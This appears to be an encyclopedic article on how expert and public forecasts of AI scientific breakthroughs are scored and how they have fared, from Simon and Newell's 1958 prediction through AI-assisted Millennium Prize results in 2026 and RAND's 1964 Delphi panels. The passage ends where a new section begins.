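# Expert forecasts of when AI will make scientific breakthroughs, and how they have fared

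## What counts as a breakthrough, and how a forecast of one is scored

Forecasts of AI breakthroughs in science are predictions of when AI systems will prove important theorems, find new algorithms or make discoveries in the natural sciences. Researchers have published such predictions since the 1950s, at first in speeches and articles, later through surveys and expert panels, and more recently in scored tournaments and on prediction platforms, where anyone can enter a probability and revise it. For most of that time nobody could check the ambitious forecasts, because the events they predicted had not happened. Since 2025 AI systems have produced results that mathematicians accept as new, so researchers can now check some of the old forecasts.

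The prediction "AI will make a major discovery by 2030" is too vague to score fairly. Two people could agree about everything that happened before 2030 and still disagree about whether it came true, so a probability attached to it has no clear meaning. Forecasters therefore start from a discovery milestone, a stated achievement such as a proof of a long-open theorem, and write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether it has happened. For a discovery, the criteria must specify what the AI found, how much of the work it did, and who must accept the result. Surveys often leave at least one of these open, so one respondent may picture a chatbot that helps a professor with a lemma, while another pictures a machine that picks its own problem and wins a Nobel Prize. Their dates could be decades apart even if they expect the same technology.

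### What the AI found

Discoveries such as theorems, algorithms, drugs and physical laws take very different amounts of time to establish. A proof is complete once somebody has checked it, but a molecule that an AI system proposes becomes a drug only if it passes years of trials in patients. A forecast about drugs is therefore partly a forecast about clinical trials.

Even within mathematics, results vary enormously in size. The twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of open problems, and AI companies like to test their systems on them. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that these problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 of them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues,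 2026) reports that most of the open problems the agent solved were quite elementary, although they had stood for decades. One, from 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for the Chinese school team.

Some problems that AI is said to have solved already had solutions in the literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that two mathematicians prompted ChatGPT to look for forgotten solutions to Erdős problems and found nine, plus partial solutions to 11 more. In a passage reproduced by Human Progress, the magazine said AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved". Most of that was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had built an original proof with little human input. Whether a forecast that "AI solves 50 open Erdős problems" was right would depend on which of these numbers counts.

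One remedy is a scale of significance that somebody fixes in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for a collection of unsolved problems that it launched in July 2026. The four tiers in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* rest mostly on who would care about a solution:

| Tier | Rough test |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
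| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with this as typical output |
| Major Advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know; a candidate for one of the year's best results |

These are still judgements, but the editors make them before anyone knows which problems will be solved. Epoch AI admits that the collection is slanted. A computer program must be able to check every answer, so the problems mostly ask for concrete objects or algorithms, and AI may be unusually good at those. Epoch AI also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. For those, a low probability of success would be correct however good the AI became.

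### How much of the work the AI did

Feng and colleagues rate the AI's contribution separately from the importance of the result, on a scale from primarily human work, through collaboration, to essentially autonomous work. The separation is useful because a result can score high on one scale and low on the other. Their clearest autonomous case is a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, for which Aletheia produced all the mathematics without human intervention. They do not claim that any of their autonomous results, including this one, is a major advance. People also contributed a fair amount to the paper. The problem grew out of earlier work by three mathematicians, and a human wrote the final text, on the principle that only humans can be accountable for what a paper contains.

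"The AI worked alone" may mean that it found a proof alone, or that it also chose the question. *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026) distinguishes these as autonomous problem solving and autonomous hypothesis generation. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to achieve the two years apart.

Published scales of autonomy differ. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has levels from 0 to 5, and a level 5 system identifies important problems and pursues them with no human intervention in the discovery process. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level is 4, where a researcher still checks in periodically, adjusts the priorities and refines the plan. Readers of the two papers would therefore interpret a survey question about "the highest level of autonomy" differently. *Mathematics* (2025) sets a stricter test,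 in which humans may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm, and the result must make sense to a human expert and matter to the scientific community.

Even a carefully written rule leaves gaps. The organisers of First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from working mathematicians, ruled in early 2026 that an AI must not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of a problem. One participating team still found it unclear what "autonomous" covered. Better wording also can't settle every dispute. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that a sceptic can always describe a joint discovery as the work of humans who used AI as a tool. The facts don't refute that description, because it is a decision about credit, so whoever writes the forecasting question has to make that decision beforehand.

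### Who has to accept the result

Forecasters often avoid writing their own criteria by borrowing somebody else's, and in mathematics they mostly borrow from two places.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students get six problems over two days. Feng and colleagues say the solutions need ingenuity but seldom take more than a few pages or go beyond the standard theorems of the school curriculum. Research, by contrast, draws on techniques from a vast literature. The people who set the problems already know the answers, so a gold medal is not a discovery, but it is a convenient marker because the contest has a fixed date and a marking scheme. In July 2025, an AI system from Google reached the gold-medal standard by fully solving five of the six problems.

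The Millennium Prize Problems are at the other extreme. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation, announced them in 2000. Its *The Millennium Prize Problems* explains that one aim was to show the public that mathematics still has many important unsolved questions. The institute offered $1 million for each of the seven problems: the Riemann hypothesis (on the distribution of prime numbers), P versus NP (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check), the Navier–Stokes problem (on the equations of fluid flow), the Yang–Mills problem (on the mathematics behind particle physics), the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s and turned down the money.

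A Millennium Prize can be awarded only years after the problem is solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets three conditions that must be met before the institute will consider a solution. The solution must have been published in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute; at least two years must have passed since publication; and mathematicians in general must have accepted it. The institute may then convene a committee, and it may decide to award nothing, without giving reasons.

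A proof checker can verify a result long before a prize can be awarded for it. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians or AI systems can write proofs so that a computer can verify every step. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two Lean organisations certified it the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). They checked separately that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis and that the proof established it. The Clay Institute cannot award its prize before late 2028, and its president has said that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that it has not decided what to do. A forecast that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2027 would therefore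 be scored as correct, while a forecast that AI would help win the prize by then would be scored as wrong.

The prize may also be a poor marker because a solver may not claim it. OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. It has said that it will not claim the money, Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting. A question that depends on the award could stay open for years, or resolve "no", for reasons unrelated to what AI can prove.

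A checked proof establishes only a formal result under stated assumptions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists what needs separate evidence: whether the formal version captures the intended mathematics, whether the result is new, whether it matters, and what humans contributed. Novelty is particularly hard to judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) objects to calling a theorem new just because it is missing from Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs. That rule would count as new both trivial statements that nobody had bothered to write down and published theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

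### Probabilities and median years

Once the criteria exist, a forecast usually takes one of two forms. The first is a probability by a date. In a copy from April 2026, *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave a 51% chance that an AI would solve a problem from Epoch AI's top tier by the end of 2027. The market uses Epoch AI's definition of a breakthrough, and its creator later ruled that problems added to the tier afterwards would also count, so the set of qualifying problems can grow while people are betting.

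The other form is a median year. Suppose seven researchers say when they expect some milestone, and answer 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and "never". The median forecast is the middle answer, 2035. A median can count "never" as a late answer, whereas an average cannot include it. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, here 2028 to 2060, and shows how little the seven agree.

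Platforms can combine the two forms by asking each person to spread probability over many dates. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a good specimen, because its wording settles all three parts of the definition: a Millennium Prize Problem, an AI "operating independently", and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In a copy from August 2025, with only 18 forecasters, the median was August 2035. The middle half of the combined distribution ran from before 2030 to October 2044. (On this platform the quartiles describe the group's pooled uncertainty about the date, which is a different thing from the spread between individual answers.)

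The same forecasters gave a 26.8% chance that it would happen before January 2030, which was then four and a half years away. Their median of 2035 is the year by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened. Readers tend to take such a median as "not until 2035", which ignores the chance of an earlier success. To judge how much an early result should surprise the forecasters, readers need the rest of the distribution, which many surveys do not publish.

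### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to mark a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. For an event that either happens or does not, the modern version is

Brier score = (p − o)²

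where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For a set of forecasts, one takes the average.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The Brier score squares each forecast's error, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% to every question. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a range from 0 to 2. Scores from different publications are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

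The score rewards honesty for a reason that takes one line of algebra. If an event really has probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. If an event has a true chance of 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 50% has 0.25, and a forecast of 0% has 0.30.

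Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. To measure it, one groups forecasts by stated probability, as *Brier score composition* (van Gelder, 2015) describes, and compares each group with what happened. About a tenth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should occur. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones.

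Superforecasters are people selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. Their record is good evidence of skill at similar questions. Several of the surveys and tournaments that include them can be used to test whether that skill carries over to AI and mathematics.

### One surprise, and a run of them

A forecaster who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance gets a poor score, 0.81, if it happens. That one result doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts and events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them occur. The result is still evidence about the individual forecast. A reader who had thought a 10% forecast and a 95% forecast equally credible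 should now favour the 95% forecast on that question by odds of 9.5 to 1.

A run of misses can be much stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single miss, but this depends on whether the milestones are related. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated milestones, the chance that five or more happen is about 1 in 600. But if all ten depend on one thing that has a 10% chance, such as whether a particular way of training models works, then all ten happen together one time in ten, and the same record reflects only one piece of bad luck.

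Real milestones in AI lie between these cases, and in mathematics they are probably closer to the second than a simple count of questions would suggest. Aletheia, the agent that solved the Erdős problems, started from the version of Google's model that had reached the gold standard at the Olympiad. Anyone who underrated that line of models was likely to be wrong about both the contest and the research problems, and a table of results would count that one error as two. Likewise, an optimist's five correct calls may come from one good guess. Experts who read the same papers and tried the same chatbots will also tend to miss in the same direction, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements would be.

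## Public predictions by scientists and laboratory heads, 1958 to 2026

The oldest forecasts of machine discovery came from individual researchers speaking or writing in public. These forecasts seldom included probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Some did include a deadline, so readers can check whether they came true in time.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the founders of AI research and had written one of the first programs that could prove theorems of logic. In November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at an Operations Research Society of America meeting in Pittsburgh. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), he and Newell predicted that a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" within ten years. Sullivan's *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997)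 reproduces three more predictions they made with the same deadline. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

Simon and Newell argued mainly from how fast the field was moving. In *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) replied to the mathematician Richard Bellman, summing up his opinion of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". A writer in Fortune (1958) was more cautious than either side, and thought a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem.

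The ten years ended in November 1967, or in 1968 counting from publication, and no computer had done it. Bellman was right that the prediction was incorrect. How late it came true depends on what "discover" means, as two famous computer proofs show.

The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two touching regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to about 1,500 configurations and having a computer check them. Colton recounts in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that critics objected because no human could repeat the check. The proof is an imperfect fulfilment of the 1958 prediction because the conjecture was more than a century old, Appel and Haken devised the argument, and the computer did an enormous routine calculation.

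The Robbins conjecture is a better candidate, because there a program found the decisive argument. The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington gave three rules from which all of Boolean algebra follows. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

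n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This equation is true in Boolean algebra, since the left side amounts to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is x. The converse, that the three rules together imply every other Boolean law, is harder to prove. Robbins and Huntington could not prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it.

EQP, a program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, settled the question. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes the proof. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had shown by hand, using insight from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that no such pair existed and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction, which took about eight days on one processor. To check the output, McCune used it to guide a second theorem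 prover to the same result, and a very simple program then checked that second proof step by step.

A human had still posed the problem, and another had found the reduction. Colton accepts that the Robbins theorem is important but says that the computer proved it without discovering it. Other programs made conjectures but left the proofs to mathematicians. One of these, Graffiti, produced conjectures in graph theory that mathematicians found interesting. Computers had both discovered and proved some results, such as very short sets of axioms for groups, but mathematicians did not consider those important. Colton surveyed the field as of 2002 and could not name one theorem that met all of Simon and Newell's conditions.

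The prediction came true in 1996, 29 years late, if the machine only had to find the proof of an important new result. If it also had to think of the statement, no proof of an old conjecture can count. Even the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would not, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the statement in 1859.

Colton gives several reasons for the delay. Simon complained to him that researchers had largely given up heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for choosing promising steps, in favour of methods that are guaranteed to find a proof eventually but have too many possibilities to search on hard problems. Few pure mathematicians used theorem provers. Colton's main explanation is that Simon and Newell had assumed the computer would work alone, whereas researchers had put far more effort into proving given statements than into finding statements worth proving.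 The chess prediction had no such ambiguity, yet it took forty years instead of ten to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### Kitano's target for 2050

Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, had already helped to start RoboCup, a robot football project that aims to beat the human world champions by 2050. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), he proposed the similar challenge of building an AI system whose biomedical discoveries would be worthy of a Nobel Prize. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) widened the challenge to science in general and added a date. The goal was for AI scientists to work autonomously and to "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

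Kitano set this as a target rather than a forecast, so if no machine has won a Nobel Prize by 2051, he won't have made a wrong prediction. He attached no probability to it, and people can sensibly set targets they expect to miss, since the attempt may produce useful things. He calls the prize a symbol for the level of discovery he has in mind, and says the real value would lie in machines that keep making discoveries. He would consider the challenge practically achieved, even without a prize, once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was a human or an AI.

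He made one real prediction in 2016, that "in the near future" AI systems would make a succession of medical discoveries and save millions of lives. It has no date, so it is harder to test than the target that accompanied it.

Kitano also drew a lesson from chess that runs against Simon's complaint. Early AI researchers had thought that brute force would fail and that heuristics were essential, but massive computation and, later, machine learning won. He listed three reasons why science may be harder than a game: the space of hypotheses is unlimited, scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and testing an idea may require a slow and costly experiment. The last two mostly don't apply to mathematics, which is one reason to expect machine discoveries there first.

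### Claims about mathematics and discovery, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 the public debate had come to focus on the Millennium Prize Problems. Vlad Tenev, a founder of the mathematical AI company Harmonic, was among the optimists. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, he cited a 43% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem or give significant help, and called the figure an underestimate. He thought AI would "for sure" be responsible for much of the one after that. A web note on the conversation, *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, also gives 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis in its full title. In an episode of the podcast Summation that was out by April 2026, Harmonic's founders expected the first such solution "by 2027-2028". AI systems played a large part in solving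 both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in autumn 2026, as Tenev had expected but somewhat earlier than he had predicted.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the boldest claim with a deadline. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on a standing panel of forecasters, quotes him as saying in January 2025 that his laboratory and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and would do it within "a year or year and a half". The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which asks whether smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, was leading the work.

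The group made progress. In November 2025 Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* reported that researchers, including Google DeepMind staff, had found new singularities in simpler relatives of the equations. A December 2025 copy of the Manifold market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* still showed only a 22% chance. Hassabis's eighteen months ended in July 2026, and in late August Gómez-Serrano was still working on the full problem, according to Brown University (2026). Days later OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem in 88 hours with 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

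Hassabis was therefore wrong about his own laboratory. As a forecast that somebody would solve a Millennium problem with AI, his statement missed by about two months, which is very close for forecasts on this subject. The September solution relied on an external force that the Clay Institute's wording allows. Scientific American explains that most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, because they had assumed it made no difference. Anyone whose forecast concerned the equations without the force could have argued in September that the question was still open.

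The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute took the opposite view from Hassabis. In June 2025 he said mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems, a remark LEAP also quotes. "Very far away" surely implies longer than the fifteen months that passed before OpenAI's announcement, though he gave no date and could reply that he was describing the AI of June 2025.

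In September 2024 Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models, accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The accusation wasn't a forecast, and Marcus may have meant only that the technology of the day gave no grounds for such hopes. Still, a large language model working with a mathematician produced the proof 26 months later.

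People have confused two statements by Terence Tao. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as quoted by Understanding AI, that mathematicians are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or else somebody must discover a new connection between two separate areas. He was describing what a proof would require, without predicting when or by whom the problem would be solved. He may be correct. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof, says that he and Claude began from two quite different ideas, and that the argument developed from one that Stepanov used for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. That sounds like a new connection, though other mathematicians have barely begun to read the 17 million lines of Lean code.

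Tao's other statement was a forecast, and it was wrong by 24 years. In mid-October 2026, 35 days before the proof, he suggested that the solution needed something beyond current AI and would come in "maybe 2050". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the remark in his newsletter, thezvi, from a list of failed predictions. His version contains an ellipsis, so Tao may have hedged more than it shows. It's hard to imagine a better-informed outsider, since Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians, had followed AI closely, and had already seen OpenAI solve Navier–Stokes and release hundreds of new results in one day.

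Some people bet money on their predictions. On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that there would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 about six weeks before the deadline. The bet shows only that Litt thought the chance of a proof was below 50%, since he would have made the same bet at 1% or at 40%.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026. Nobody can settle what counts as an insight, and by a generous standard one new lemma would have been enough, so the prediction was almost bound to come true. Andrei Sobolevsky, a mathematician who directs a school at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, made a forecast that was much easier to prove wrong. Writing for the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI in September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes announcement,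 he guessed that mathematicians would see solutions to most or all of the five remaining problems within five to ten years. He warned that he would probably be wrong, and offered to laugh at the forecast in 2036, or to drink champagne to his mistake if all five were solved by New Year. The first of the five was solved in November 2026.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Testable? | Result by early December 2026 |
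|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | November 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | November 1967 | Yes, apart from "discover" and "important" | Wrong |
| Vlad Tenev | 2024 | Over 43% that AI solves the next Millennium problem or helps significantly | None | Yes, once somebody solves one | AI solved it |
| Gary Marcus | September 2024 | Talk of AI proving the Riemann hypothesis is misleading | None | Barely | Proof with AI 26 months later |
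| Matt Schwartz, against Daniel Litt | December 2024 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | End of 2026 | Yes | Schwartz won |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | Google DeepMind and partners solve a Millennium problem | About July 2026 | Yes | Missed; OpenAI announced a solution in September |
| Clay Institute president | June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the problems | None | Only loosely | OpenAI's solution 15 months later |
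| Sam Altman | 2025 | AI produces novel insights | 2026 | Hardly; "insight" has no definition | Right on most readings |
| Terence Tao | March 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis needs new mathematics or a new connection | None | Yes, by studying the proof | Undecided |
| Harmonic's founders | By April 2026 | First Millennium problem solved with AI | 2027–2028 | Yes | Happened in 2026 |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI "maybe 2050" | About 2050 | Yes | 24 years too late |
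| Andrei Sobolevsky | September 2026 | Most or all of the five remaining problems solved | 2031–2036 | Yes | One solved, four open |

### Why the remembered predictions are a poor sample

People remember predictions that were striking when made or look striking afterwards, and this distorts the record. *Are Mathematicians in Jeopardy* (2011), a blog post, noted that IBM's two famous AI victories, at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy!, were fifteen years and six days apart. It added the same interval again to reach 22 February 2026, and described an imaginary scenario in which an IBM machine claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on that day. The real announcement came nine months later. In July 2026 someone posting as Myk wrote that the hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day the Lean organisations certified the proof.

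Neither example is evidence of much foresight. The 2011 date came from numerology about a company that had nothing to do with the result. Myk's post was a piece of fiction in which the proof fits in a tweet and Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February. If enough people name dates, somebody will be right by chance. For example, if a thousand people each pick a random day from a five-year period, the chance that at least one lands within a day of the event is about 80%. We can't learn anything from the correct guess without knowing about the other 999, and nobody keeps a list of them.

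Vague predictions are also difficult to use, because without a date they cannot be shown to have failed. The mathematician Paul Cohen believed that computers would replace mathematicians at some point in the future, according to Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result*. Sceptics such as Marcus and the Clay president are similarly hard to prove wrong, because someone who says "not soon" can decide later how long "soon" was.

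Some well-known remarks are about what would follow from a breakthrough. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. An AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and Sutherland's conclusion is now in dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, treats the proof as the warning sign that people had named in advance. Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that skill at the hardest mathematics doesn't carry over to much outside mathematics and coding.

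### Did insiders do better than outsiders?

People who run AI laboratories know things the public doesn't, but they also gain when investors, customers and recruits believe a breakthrough is near. Hassabis was describing his own laboratory's project, and Tenev was predicting the success of the kind of system his company sells. On the LEAP panel, forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's statement as strong, concrete evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed corporate announcements in general.

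An interested person's statement can still be evidence, but usually weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that a laboratory head would say "we're close" 80% of the time if the laboratory really were close, and 40% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the statement should then double the odds. Someone who had thought success 10% likely should move to about 18%, which is a real change but far from confidence. (These percentages are invented. Nobody has measured how often laboratory heads say such things when they aren't close.)

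Judging by the record from 2024 to 2026, insiders made better forecasts. Hassabis and Tenev both expected a solution within a few years and were roughly right, while Marcus, the Clay president and Tao all expected, or seemed to expect, a much longer wait. But that is only five people, and two of the sceptics never gave a date. If accuracy were unrelated to where people worked, the two company heads would still be the two most accurate of the five one time in ten. The forecasts were also judged by just two results, which came within three months of each other and from the same generation of language models, so they were not five independent tests.

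Hassabis's case also shows how narrow inside knowledge can be. He knew about a serious attempt on Navier–Stokes, but a rival solved the problem first, and he had no special access to the rival's work. Although he headed an AI laboratory, he was nearly as much of an outsider as Tao to the events that mattered most.

Earlier forecasts show the opposite pattern. Simon and Newell knew the field as well as anyone in 1957 and had seen their own program prove theorems, yet they missed by at least 29 years. Bellman, who thought them irresponsible, and the Fortune writer, who would say only "someday", did better. Trusting the people building AI would have worked in 2025 but failed for decades before that. Someone who predicts every year that the breakthrough is a year or two away will also be right eventually, and the final prediction alone doesn't show whether they had good reasons for it.

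## Delphi panels, small surveys and interviews with researchers

Surveys avoid the selection bias of remembered predictions, because the organiser chooses the people and questions in advance and keeps the dull answers along with the bold ones. The first surveys to ask about thinking machines, in the 1960s and 1970s, each had fewer than a hundred respondents. Their questions about machines were mostly about tools or general intelligence rather than scientific discovery.

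### How a Delphi panel works

A Delphi panel is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer separately, learn only what the group as a whole thinks and what reasons anonymous colleagues have given, and may then revise their answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that advised the military, developed the method. According to Cuhls (2016), its original purpose was to assess science and technology, and especially to estimate when something would become reality. The researchers wanted a group's judgement without the drawbacks of a committee, where an eloquent or eminent member can sway the rest and people dislike giving up an opinion they have stated in public.

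The best-known early example is the one that Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. There were six panels, including one on scientific breakthroughs and one on automation, and each received four questionnaires roughly two months apart. The science panel worked like this:

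1. Members named inventions and breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members spread their probability over a series of periods, the last of which was "later than 2013, or never". The organisers worked out the year by which each person's probability reached 50%, and then took the median and quartiles of those years.
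3. The organisers announced the ten items on which members broadly agreed and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 for more questions, reworded some of them, and asked members with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
4. Members saw the majority opinion beside the dissenters' reasons, and answered again.

One item was first worded as "chemical control over heredity". The median forecast was 1993, and the middle half of answers ran from 1982 to 2033. In the third round the item became control over hereditary defects, and the median moved to 2000. Some panel members objected that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo. The final wording required only that the technique be feasible, whether or not society accepted it. The median stayed at 2000, and the middle half of answers had narrowed to 1990–2010.

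### What the RAND panels expected, and what happened

The table gives final answers for eight items. For entries with "between", the median comes from the item's place in a list that Gordon and Helmer sorted by date.

| Item | Median year (middle half of answers) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control by a pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 (1970–1983) | Right, though the pill was already on sale |
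| Automated language translators | Between 1971 and 1975 | Decades too early |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion plant supplies a grid yet |
| A primitive form of artificial life, at least self-replicating molecules | Between 1986 and 1990 | Right on the weaker reading; chemists made simple ones from 1986 |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | Wrong |
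| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Wrong |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Right; doctors reported a successful gene therapy for an immune deficiency in 2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2020 (1990–never) | Implants let paralysed people control computers, which is much less |

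The gene therapy forecast is impressive because the panel made it 36 years ahead. The computing forecasts gave dates that were far too early. By 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. The table includes only eight of the 56 items on the two panels' final lists, so it doesn't show how accurate the panels were overall.

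RAND wrote in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) that many of the predictions had come true, and gave artificial organs as an example. A fair verdict would need to cover every prediction, including the ambiguously worded ones. For example, the science panel expected a reformed physical theory between 1975 and 1983, with less confusion between quantum theory and relativity and a simpler theory of particles. Physicists did assemble the standard model of particle physics in the 1970s, but they still have no accepted quantum theory of gravity, so the forecast could be marked right or wrong depending on how it is read.

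Other forecasters of the period also did poorly. The American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations for the year 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving found that about 45% had come true. Kahn and Wiener hedged their list in several ways, so they might not have accepted this as a test, but on the natural reading they were badly overconfident.

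In the RAND study, neither the science panel's final list nor the automation panel's included a machine proving a theorem or making a discovery, although Simon and Newell had made their prediction only a few years before. A member of the science panel did propose that scientists would come to use intelligent machines as "colleagues" rather than servants, an idea that surprised Gordon and Helmer. But it was not among the four changes in scientific practice that the panel agreed were both desirable and likely. The only one of those four that involved computers was automated information retrieval.

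The IQ item is the closest substitute, but the forecasts changed with its wording. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the respondents answered "never". They replaced this with the IQ test, and the median became 1995. When they added that "comprehends" meant only an ability to respond to printed questions, the median moved to 1990. The new question was much easier to score, but it was now about passing exams.

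### Agreement and accuracy

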